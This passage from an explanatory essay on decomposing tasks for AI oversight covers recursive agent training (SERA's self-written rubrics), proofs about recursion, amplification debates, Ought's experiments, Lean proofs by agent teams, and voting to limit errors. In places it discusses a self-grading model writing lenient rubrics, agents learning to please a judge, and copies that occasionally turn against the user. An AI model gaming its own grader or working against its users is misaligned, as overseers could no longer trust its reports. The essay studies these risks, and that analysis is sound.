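RAO requires checking whether every subtask succeeded, though success doesn't show that a subtask was worth doing. In the crafting game, a program can check that an item exists. For the research questions and the transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge each subtask, which gets expensive when a tree contains dozens of agents.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, address both problems with a method called SERA. The model learns to write rubrics for its own subtasks, and a separate reward covers how it splits the task. A subtask goes like this:

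1. Before it launches a child, the parent writes a rubric of weighted criteria. The rubric can't change afterwards, so the parent can't adapt it to whatever the child happens to do.
2. The child works on the subtask.
3. A separate run of the same model decides whether the child completed the subtask. If not, the score is zero. If so, it scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores.
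4. The total is the child's reward. The root agent's reward still comes from a check of the whole task.

Suppose the subtask is to chop a carrot in a kitchen that several agents share. The rubric gives 0.5 for having the carrot, 0.3 for chopping it and 0.2 for putting the knife back where others can use it. A child agent that chops the carrot but keeps the knife gets 0.8, whereas RAO would have given it only a pass or fail.

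A model that marks its own work has an obvious temptation, which is to write rubrics that everybody passes. SERA therefore trains the rubric writing against outside verdicts. The researchers copy the environment at the moment of delegation and run the subtask eight times. A program or a judge model labels each run a success or a failure. For every pair of a successful run and a failed one, the rubric incurs a penalty of

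max(0, δ − s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ is its score for the success, s₀ is its score for the failure, and δ is the lead that the success ought to have. Say that δ is 0.2. A rubric that scores the success 0.9 and the failure 0.3 has no penalty. One that gives both full marks has a penalty of 0.2, so leniency doesn't pay. One that gets them the wrong way round, at 0.4 and 0.9, has a penalty of 0.7. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, the rubric has nothing to rank and SERA skips the group.

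The order of the scores is essential. EvoRubrics, which trains rubrics for medical questions, partly rewards a rubric for spreading its scores widely. When Lyu and colleagues added a similar reward to theirs, average success in the crafting game fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. A rubric that gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.1 has the same spread as a backwards one that gives successes 0.1 and failures 0.9, so both earn the same reward for spread. This result doesn't show that the spread reward harms EvoRubrics, where it is one of four parts of the reward and most of the others involve a reference rubric.

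### Credit for the split itself

SERA's other addition is a reward for delegating. If the root task succeeds, each delegation receives a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves (agents that launch no other agents) that lie beneath it. For example, a delegation that leads to four of a tree's ten leaves receives 0.4. If the root task fails, every delegation receives zero.

This discourages delegating trivial subtasks, since each is only one leaf among many, but the number of leaves is a crude measure of useful work. An agent that passes its entire task to a single copy gets credit for every leaf beneath that copy, although it hasn't split anything. A delegation also earns more if the child divides its work into smaller pieces, whether or not the pieces are useful. Caps on depth and on the number of steps limit this. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that counting all leaves equally is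 a weakness and suggest weighting them by importance.

They tested SERA on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, in which several agents cook in a shared kitchen. The kitchen agents may need the same knife, or have to wait for someone to open a door. The table gives average success rates over three runs, in percent:

| Training | Crafting game | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.93 | 51.93 |
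| Rubric scores, but no training in writing rubrics | 72.26 | 51.10 |
| Rubric scores, with training in writing rubrics | 74.84 | 60.26 |
| Full SERA, which adds credit for splitting | 74.31 | 65.07 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Gandhi and colleagues' own results for RAO, because Lyu and colleagues reran RAO with shallower trees and fewer steps per agent, and added an extreme difficulty level to the test.

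The credit for splitting had a mixed effect. In the crafting game it lowered the average by 0.53 points, which is well within the variation between runs. In the kitchen it raised the average by 4.81 points. Success rose by 8.6 points on hard kitchen tasks and 17.4 on extreme ones, but fell by 7.6 on medium ones. The full method's kitchen results had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs, so three runs are too few to show how large the benefit is. A benefit in the kitchen and none in the crafting game would make sense, because a recipe already determines how to split a crafting task, while a kitchen task is easy to split badly when two cooks need the same knife. When Lyu and colleagues gave RAO the same credit without the rubrics, it made almost no difference in either setting.

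Rubric training did more, adding 2.6 points in the crafting game and 9.2 in the kitchen. Lyu and colleagues think this is because learning to judge subtasks also makes a model better at solving them, since the same parameters do both jobs. One of their tests counts against this. A model trained to write rubrics, but still given RAO's pass-or-fail rewards, scored 3.5 points higher than plain RAO in the crafting game but 6.3 points lower in the kitchen. However, rubric training also took up some of the updates that would otherwise have gone to solving tasks. It seems more likely that good rubrics help mainly by giving the agents better rewards.

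The rubrics reduce the number of calls to an outside judge model. On the kitchen tasks, SERA made about 36,000 calls during training, compared with 148,000 for RAO, although its training took 24 hours instead of 13. The rubrics can also be used after training. Kitchen success rose from 65.07% to 67.50% when the trained model made a second attempt at subtasks and kept whichever attempt its rubric scored higher.

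### When nobody can check the root task

All of these methods depend on some kind of check. A program confirms that the agent has made the item or cooked the meal, and DeepDive's questions come with known answers. SERA replaces much of the judging with the model's own rubrics, but it still needs outside judgments to train them and a verified result for the root task. Lyu and colleagues leave tasks without such a result to future work. Amplification is meant for those tasks, which have no external measure of success.

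When the tree of agents has to choose between two transit designs, nobody can say whether it succeeded, so the root agent has no reward and SERA can't give any delegation credit. A judge model could score the final report instead, but the agents might just learn to please the judge, as models trained on human approval learned to please their human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Judging each subtask separately could even make matters worse. A child can perfectly complete the subtask "List the advantages of the cheaper design", so a judge that checks only whether the child did its job would pass it. Under RAO, the parent would then receive its full bonus even if it never asked for the disadvantages, because leaving them out would not make any child fail or lower any score.

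An alternative is to train a decomposer on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Some evidence suggests that it can carry over between kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's splits, and it also improved on tasks unrelated to its examples. But it learned by imitation, and those tasks had known answers too. The evidence for RAO and SERA comes only from the kinds of task used in training, including harder versions with deeper recipes or longer texts. Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of task and name transfer between kinds as an important next step. They also point out that their subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the parent task, while real projects mix different sorts of work, such as searching, checking and writing.

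Another difference, which more varied training tasks might not fix, is how easy it is to notice an omission. In the crafting game, a missing ingredient stops the recipe, so the model gets immediate feedback on every omission. But a transit report that leaves out night-shift workers still looks finished. A decomposer trained only on tasks like the crafting game would never have had to look for parts whose absence nobody would notice.

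## Whether complex tasks can be decomposed

Nobody can train a decomposer to find a good split if the task doesn't have one. People who argue about the decomposability assumption often have different claims in mind:

- Some split helps, so that several copies of a model working on parts of the task do at least slightly better than one copy.
- Small pieces are enough, because every task reduces to pieces that a person could do quickly while knowing little about the rest.
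- A trained model can find the split.
- The split is affordable, so that dividing the work costs less than the better answer is worth.

Christiano and colleagues' 2018 amplification paper requires only that some way of splitting up tasks lets a team of copies of the model X do better than a single copy. But this has to hold in every round, because progress would stop once the team did no better than one copy. If each round made X 10% better, X would be about twice as good after seven rounds and nearly 100 times as good after 48. Distillation, which trains a new X to imitate the team, also has to lose less than amplification gains. If the team is 10% better than X but the new X keeps only 90% of the team's performance, X ends the round slightly worse than it started (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

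A task can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Ten specialists may finish a research project faster than one, although each has to understand most of it. A task may have a good split that no training method would find. A split that works may also use far more resources than it is worth, as it did on the research questions that Gandhi and colleagues' single agent could answer.

### Any computation can be split

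*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively into pieces that each need very little working memory.

The language model has two commands. "Call" pauses the current text and opens a new one that contains only a subtask. "Return" deletes the subtask's working and adds its answer to the paused text. Paused texts can accumulate in storage, so only the current text has to fit in the model's context, the amount of text it can read at once.

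Let n be the length of the input and S the length of the context, with S at least n. Without calls, the model can solve only problems that take up to about S² steps. With unlimited calls, it can solve every problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, where O(S) means some fixed multiple of S. Put the other way round, a computation of T steps needs a context of

n + O(log T).

The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so a trillion-step computation needs room for the input and some multiple of 40 symbols. A model that wrote all its working in one text would instead need a context of at least about a million symbols.

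A miniature computer shows how this is possible. It consists of a row of cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's content from what that cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier. To find the content of cell 7 after step 20, the model generates three sub-questions, about cells 6, 7 and 8 after step 19, and applies the rule to the answers. Each sub-question splits into three more about step 18, and this continues back to step 0, where the input gives the answers. Answering any one question requires at most the input, a cell number, a step number and three short answers.

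The same example shows what the theorem leaves open. The tree is 20 levels deep for 20 steps, so a trillion-step computation split the same way would need a trillion levels. The bottom level has about 3.5 billion questions (3^20), although the whole tree contains at most 441 different ones. A system that stored its answers could avoid most of the repetition, but Yang, Srebro and Li's basic model doesn't store them.

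A piece may also need the entire input, so the theorem doesn't help with a task that is too long to read. Ought hoped for a stronger result. It wanted to give each person perhaps 15 minutes' work on a small part of a problem.

The most serious limit for amplification is that the pieces may mean nothing to a person. Suppose the row of cells is comparing two transit designs. Someone who works out what cell 6 contained after step 19 can't tell that the computation is about transit, let alone that it ignores night-shift workers, because the split keeps each piece small by removing everything a person could have judged.

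The benefit of recursion also depends on its depth. Yang, Srebro and Li show that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve no more than a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. Zhang et al. and Gandhi et al. tested recursive systems that went only a few levels deep, so the gains they found probably came from something else, such as models making fewer mistakes on shorter texts.

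The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to split a task. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false values to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. Each call fixed the value of one more variable. The model solved 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones. It solved 64% of hard puzzles, which weren't in its training, and guessing would solve 50% of them. Larger models without this training scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles.

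They also trained a tiny network to search through Go positions on a four-by-four board. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, it reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a network that wrote the search as one text. On ordinary test positions, it read at most 54 tokens at once, while the other network read up to 16,356.

In both experiments, though, a conventional search program produced the examples that the models copied. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to follow a recursive decomposition, but they don't show that it can discover one.

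### What the quantifier analogy leaves out

Leike and colleagues also used an analogy from complexity theory to argue that recursion extends what people can supervise. Their formula, ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), means that there is a plan x that the user still approves after hearing any objection y. Each further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for all". The mathematics is sound, and one of Yang, Srebro and Li's two proofs uses a classical result about the same kind of alternation, but the analogy assumes a lot.

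It treats φ as a quick and reliable check. If an assistant objects that a tunnel would pass through unstable clay, a user who doesn't understand the objection may approve the tunnel anyway, and φ is then true of a bad plan. Adding levels helps only if somebody can eventually turn the objection into something the user can judge.

The analogy also works best when a short objection is decisive. A user might accept a transit plan that runs 10% over budget, or one that opens two years late, but not a plan that does both. An assistant that raises one problem at a time would never change the user's mind. It could easily combine two problems into one objection, but a plan may have fifty small problems, which are harder to combine.

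And "for all y" covers every objection that exists, but the formula gives no method for training an assistant to find them.

### Ideas that may not divide

In an exchange with Christiano, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a team of limited workers could have an idea that none of them can understand. His example was a long series of workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. Yudkowsky thinks no everyday comparison could explain the method to someone who doesn't know calculus well enough for them to design anything with it.

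The workers could still carry out the steps blindly, like people filling in cells in the miniature computer. Yudkowsky argues that their good intentions wouldn't then protect anyone, because workers who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the system is using it to do good or harm.

The theorem guarantees that a split exists, but it may be the kind of split Yudkowsky warns about. Amplification needs pieces that are small and that a person also understands well enough to apply their values to.

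Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts isn't automatically well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to build weak agents free of those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

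Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that improvement would continue. He described a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. A developer could train a second network to directly produce the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, let it run further from there, and repeat the process. This would work only as long as extra running time kept improving the moves. The training would rely only on the network's own evaluation of moves, not on who wins each game, and that evaluation might settle on a mediocre move.

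Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time to work. Whether he is right may well depend on the task. His view is more plausible for designing a tram network than for inventing a new branch of mathematics.

Part of Yudkowsky's example is out of date. Current models start out knowing calculus and can read hundreds of pages at once, so they don't need second derivatives explained from scratch. But the same difficulty still arises with any idea that is new to all the workers.

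Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a real example of a complex task. Anthropic recounts that Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and that a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into the checking. The repair took about a year. Wiles worked on it by himself before Richard Taylor, who had once been his student, joined him. Wiles had almost given up when he saw that an approach he had discarded earlier would close the gap.

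A worker given only the gap as a subtask wouldn't have known about the discarded approach. A good decomposer might have asked, "Which abandoned methods could help here?" and given someone the notes. But thinking to ask that question would have been a large part of the insight.

### Companies as evidence

Christiano and colleagues expect real tasks to be decomposable because organisations often outperform individuals. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite lesson from organisations. He thinks anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide up problems.

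An engineer who shares this view gave examples from his own work. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes the team solved a problem with a chip by recognising that they had slightly misunderstood the users' requirements. Ten people could build such a device, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and came to understand much of the same material. He expects that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

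Wentworth also argues that cooperation between somebody who knows what they want and somebody who knows how to do it has never worked very well. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants, so an owner who was also a lawyer would usually end up with a better contract. Product designers and programmers have the same difficulty. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but still have no general solution.

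In recursive reward modelling, the user is in a similar position to a client hiring a lawyer. The client can't ask for a clause they have never heard of, and may not be able to tell a careful lawyer from one who is only confident. Assistants are supposed to help the user with both problems, but the user has to judge the assistants too.

Still, the owner usually gets a better contract with the lawyer than without one. Wentworth's examples suggest that dividing a task has drawbacks, but they don't show that it fails to help. They also come from experience rather than measurement, and they depend on how slowly two people exchange information. A model could read every document the business has produced, which few lawyers would do.

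Wentworth also points to a relay programming experiment from autumn 2018, in which players worked on a problem for ten minutes each and then passed their code to somebody new. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant told him that players spent much of their time catching up on the notes, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem. The format was a harsh test because players inherited half-finished attempts instead of self-contained subtasks. One researcher had predicted that the relay would be more than 50 times slower on a hard problem, and thought the method would have done much better with 30 minutes per player.

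Defenders of amplification have replied that AI copies differ from employees in important ways:

| Reply | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|
| Copies of one model share the same goals, while economic explanations of inefficient firms mostly assume that people's interests differ. | Startups of about 20 people who did mostly share a goal still had trouble coordinating. |
| Developers can teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy it, while a company has to train every employee. | He accepts this, but thinks that it should then be central to the proposals and that people should test it. |
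| If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no company can. | Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he wants a specific reason to expect the trend to reverse. |

Being able to copy a well-trained worker is an advantage that no company has. Copying makes it easier to carry out a decomposition, but it doesn't make it possible to decompose a task that otherwise couldn't be.

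Wentworth also worries that a worker deep in the tree might ignore the subtask and reply with a striking claim that the person at the top supposedly needs to hear. Each reader who finds the claim compelling would pass it up another level, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the claims that reach the top would be the ones people most like to pass on, even if everyone meant well. He would be much more optimistic if workers could test claims by running experiments.

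Wentworth still expects a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone. He therefore accepts the claim that the amplification paper relies on, at least for small teams, but he rejects the claim that every important problem reduces to small pieces. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but a scheme that recursively splits every problem can fail because of a single necessary piece that nobody can divide.

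A decomposer could give such a piece whole to the strongest model available. Someone would then have to judge that model's answer without splitting it up, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought directly tested whether small pieces are enough, using arguments about film reviews. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim by listing subclaims and backing each with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

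The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step looked likely enough.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which 24 were true. When judges saw a claim with no evidence, they did no better than guessing. When quotations supported the claim directly, 11 claims passed and nine of them were true. With subclaims added, 11 passed and ten were true. This is encouraging, because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. But both versions rejected more than half of the true claims, and their accuracy was 65% and 69%, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim.

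Even these figures overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for passing a claim after seeing the results, and chose it separately for each version. Under three other rules, accuracy was 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so a small change in how Ought combined their estimates could change the verdict. The experiment also doesn't show that adding subclaims helped, since the two versions differ by only a claim or two.

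The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full review. Ought describes the pattern as

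P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim is fairly likely given only the quotation, but very unlikely given the full review. The second expert couldn't convey this because the evidence was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and quotations were limited to about 200.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both were true, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to connect the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because no quotation from the review could show what the argument had left out.

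Under one intermediate rule, nine false claims passed, and the judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. Twelve true claims failed, often because the experts had made a poor case. In other cases the evidence was too indirect to quote. For example, one review has a paragraph about a decent woman who suffers a string of small cruelties until she snaps, and only the paragraph as a whole conveys that the film is good.

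Ought expected larger trees and written objections to help, but hadn't tried them. Current models might judge the steps more consistently than Ought's participants did. More consistent judging wouldn't solve the problem of the activists, because the judges there reasoned sensibly from what they could see.

### When a computer can check the pieces

Dividing up work has been much more successful in mathematics. In 2026, teams of AI agents rewrote several very long proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

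*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes a platform for dividing up such work. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can submit a "proof-sketch", which proves the theorem assuming that certain other statements, called lemmas, are true. Lean can check the sketch before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each unproved lemma then becomes a separate task that any agent can take on.

One of their examples concerns hypercubes. A square has four corners, a cube has eight, and an n-dimensional hypercube has 2ⁿ. If somebody chooses more than half of the corners, at least one chosen corner must have √n or more chosen neighbours. In nine dimensions, for example, any 257 of the 512 corners include one with at least three chosen neighbours. The proof represents the chosen corners as a table of numbers and studies its largest eigenvalue, L, which measures how strongly the table can stretch a list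 of numbers. Two lemmas together show that L is at least √n. A third shows that some chosen corner has at least L chosen neighbours. The theorem follows from

chosen neighbours ≥ L ≥ √n.

A reader can see that this last step is right without knowing how to prove any of the lemmas. Lean does the same for much longer sketches and rejects any sketch with a gap, so a computer checks the split itself as well as the pieces. Ought's judges had to make a similar check, deciding whether a claim followed from its subclaims, and they often missed the gap. A missing piece in a transit report might also go unnoticed.

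The formal statement of a lemma also gives an agent everything it needs to check a proof of that lemma, so it can work on the lemma without reading the main theorem. A badly chosen lemma wastes effort but can't produce a false result. In the hypercube project, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved, and the first agent then added the missing condition. Chen and colleagues explain that people don't have to trust how the agents split up the proof, because they can rely on Lean to check the result.

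The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026 used the Prove2Me platform. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and the final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. On Prove2Me, the agents used a graph of theorem statements to decide what to prove next. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise, but gave no other mathematical help.

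The agents made an enormous number of small splits, but mathematicians had made the most important ones decades earlier. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof, and their milestones closely matched the structure of the original.

A second run left more of the splitting to the agents. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic supplied 60 statements (the theorem and 59 intermediate results), plus definitions, a short outline of the classical approach and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. One lead agent and 999 helpers had to do the rest. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent built a database for assigning tasks and sharing notes, then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers.

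After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead agent set aside 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten. After finishing those, the team returned to the hard ones, and helpers increasingly created their own subtasks without waiting for instructions.

The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. The lead agent eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours. The complete proof followed 18 minutes later. It was a seventh as long as the first proof and took a third as many output tokens.

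This is strong evidence that a model can find a deep and useful way to split a task without a person or a special platform to organise it. The agents could fail often because Lean rejects bad proofs without using anybody's time. A lead agent can therefore assign hundreds of helpers to a result that looks almost hopeless, which would be impractical if a person had to read every attempt.

Even so, the agents started from 60 statements that somebody else had chosen and were reconstructing mathematics that people had already worked out, so the run is weaker evidence about the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

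People have also divided up new mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of every finite group, and according to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*, about 100 authors proved it across several hundred articles. But each piece was a research article, not a short task for somebody who knew little about the rest. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought the proof was too long for people to translate into Lean but would suit AI, because its arguments need much less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does.

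Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has used agents to produce a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, a member of the company's technical staff says that it imposed a loose hierarchy and that the agents found their own tasks within it.

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that a system had proved were faithful to the original mathematics. On their platform, a person therefore has to approve the main goal, the definitions and the milestones. To make this easier, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the two versions. Agents can add any number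 of other lemmas without approval.

In a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person has little to approve beyond the top-level statement, which fits on one line and was already in Lean's main library. Nobody can write a comparable formal statement of "this is the better transit system", so a person or a model has to judge whether the subtasks together complete the whole task, and each subtask may need judgement as well.

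## How errors in subtasks reach the final answer

Outside mathematics, there is no proof checker to reject bad subanswers, so some will be wrong. Their effect on the final answer depends on how deep the decomposition tree is, how many subanswers each answer needs, and whether mistakes tend to happen together.

### How errors add up

Suppose that the model X gets a fraction e of the questions at one level of the tree wrong. An answer at the next level needs k correct subanswers, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most k times e. A new X then learns to imitate the combined answers and makes some extra mistakes of its own, at a rate δ. So

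e_d ≤ k × e_(d−1) + δ,

where d is the number of levels. Starting from e₁ = δ and applying this repeatedly gives

e_d ≤ δ(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)) = δ(k^d − 1)/(k − 1).

With two subanswers per question and δ = 0.1%, the total error is at most 6.3% at depth 6. At depth 10 the bound is 102.3%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. If the mistakes were independent and each one made the final answer wrong, the error rate at depth 10 would be about 64%.

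δ also includes the decomposer's mistakes. If a learned decomposer asks a useless subquestion 1% of the time, δ rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the limit at depth 6 rises from 6.3% to 69.3%. A decomposer that is right 99% of the time may therefore be too unreliable for a deep tree.

Christiano and colleagues observed both parts of the formula in their shuffling problem. X was less accurate than the team it was imitating, and this gap is δ. At each level, the team was also slightly less accurate than X alone was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X. These drops in accuracy were small, but the hardest questions had only five levels. At δ = 0.1%, the limit for five levels is 3.1%.

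The formula gives the worst case, and tasks differ a lot in how close they come to it. Shuffling comes close, because one wrong position leaves the item in the wrong place at the end unless a second mistake happens to undo the first. Many real questions can still be answered correctly despite small errors. If one transit design is 30% cheaper than the other, a cost estimate that is 2% too high won't change which one comes out cheaper.

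Leike and colleagues list the accumulation of errors as an open question for recursive reward modelling. They argue that a series of agents could be aligned by a process like proof by induction, in which each agent helps train an aligned successor. That argument fails if errors grow from one agent to the next.

### Voting and rechecking

The simplest remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

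3e²(1 − e) + e³.

Voting once at the end cuts an error rate of 6.3% to about 1.1%. Voting on every subanswer works even better. In the example with δ = 0.1%, it would hold the error rate at about 0.1% however deep the tree was, and it would stop errors from growing for any δ up to about 4%. That improvement would easily justify making three times as many calls to X.

Unfortunately, X is a single trained model. If training has taught it the wrong answer to a question, it will probably give that answer all three times. An average error rate of 6.3% can hide very different patterns:

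| How X's mistakes are spread | One attempt | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| A 6.3% chance of error on every question | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Always wrong on 6.3% of questions, always right on the rest | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Wrong 90% of the time on 7% of questions, always right on the rest | 6.3% | 6.8% |

In the last case voting makes things slightly worse, because it turns a likely mistake into a nearly certain one.

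Christiano addressed this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. He worried about agents that usually behave well but occasionally turn against the user. If each of ten agents does so 1% of the time and one bad agent can ruin the result, the team fails 9.6% of the time. He suggested that three agents discuss each decision, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals they approve of. Two of the three would be bad only about 0.03% of the time. When one is bad, the scheme relies on the two good agents recognising good proposals at least somewhat better than chance.

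He also explained why this is harder than ordinary error correction in computing, where the good copies have one right answer to agree on. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent picks among them at random. If the good agents can't agree on one of the 99, voting can't push the error rate below 1%. On a long project, three good agents may each have a sensible plan, but choosing one agent's first step commits the group to a plan that the other two may not be able to finish. One bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could also probably steer the vote.

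Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the task. Reliability amplification therefore reduces capability somewhat, and ordinary amplification reduces reliability somewhat, so a scheme that alternates between them must gain more of each than it loses. Christiano thought such a net gain plausible but far from certain. He treated inputs that reliably mislead every copy as a separate problem, because adding copies doesn't help when the same bad argument persuades all of them.

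Another remedy is to split tasks in a way that corrects earlier mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did for finding shortest routes. When the decomposer H is asked for the first stop on a route, it asks X the same question, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If only one candidate is next to the starting point, H returns that one. If both are, H asks X about the distances and returns the closer one. X then learns from H's choice, so its next answer should be a little better than its last.

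This kind of training can shrink mistakes instead of passing them on, which the formula above does not account for. The training works well here partly because H can reliably check which points are neighbours.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can keep a very long task free of errors when mistakes are mostly independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would typically make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves.

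The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each vote on each move. The model saw the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept collecting votes until one answer led every other by three. If the model is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

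1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the lead required. For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The system made every move correctly.

This works only if the pieces are small. If the researchers had asked the same model for 1,000 moves at a time, only about 37% of its answers would have been completely right, and the votes would have been split among a huge number of different sequences. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each piece.

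The mistakes weren't perfectly independent. When answers ran past about 700 tokens, the model was wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because its reasoning had gone wrong early and then kept repeating itself. The system discarded long or badly formatted answers and sampled new ones, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, but the model sometimes read disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top one and chose the wrong disk to move. The correct move eventually won the vote. If the model had misread the list more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

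Meyerson and colleagues, not the model, designed the decomposition. They made each step a single move and put the strategy in every prompt. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Language models often suggest this strategy themselves, but here they only had to carry it out. The researchers describe finding good decompositions automatically as a separate, open question.

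In a small test on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system then split the pieces again, up to five levels deep, and used voting to choose the answers too. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is good evidence that voting can improve a split as well as an answer. Votes on products are easy to count because correct answers are identical, but good reports on a transit line will differ, so somebody has to decide which ones agree before counting the votes.

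### How often copies make the same mistake

The Hanoi result seems to be unusual. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies on maths, science and general knowledge. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' mistakes, then N copies are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.78. Depending on the model, 30 copies were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters, and going from two voters to 30 raised average accuracy by at most 1.3 points on any of the five tests.

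On school maths problems, a single copy of the model was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. Voting couldn't select those extra correct answers because the most common answer was wrong. Making the answers more random didn't help one of the models tested, because the added variety was spread over wrong answers.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current systems, because the prompts made most of the models answer before reasoning. The two models that reasoned first made less correlated mistakes (0.66, against 0.81 for the others), and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when 30 copies voted instead of one copy answering alone. Even for these models, 30 copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

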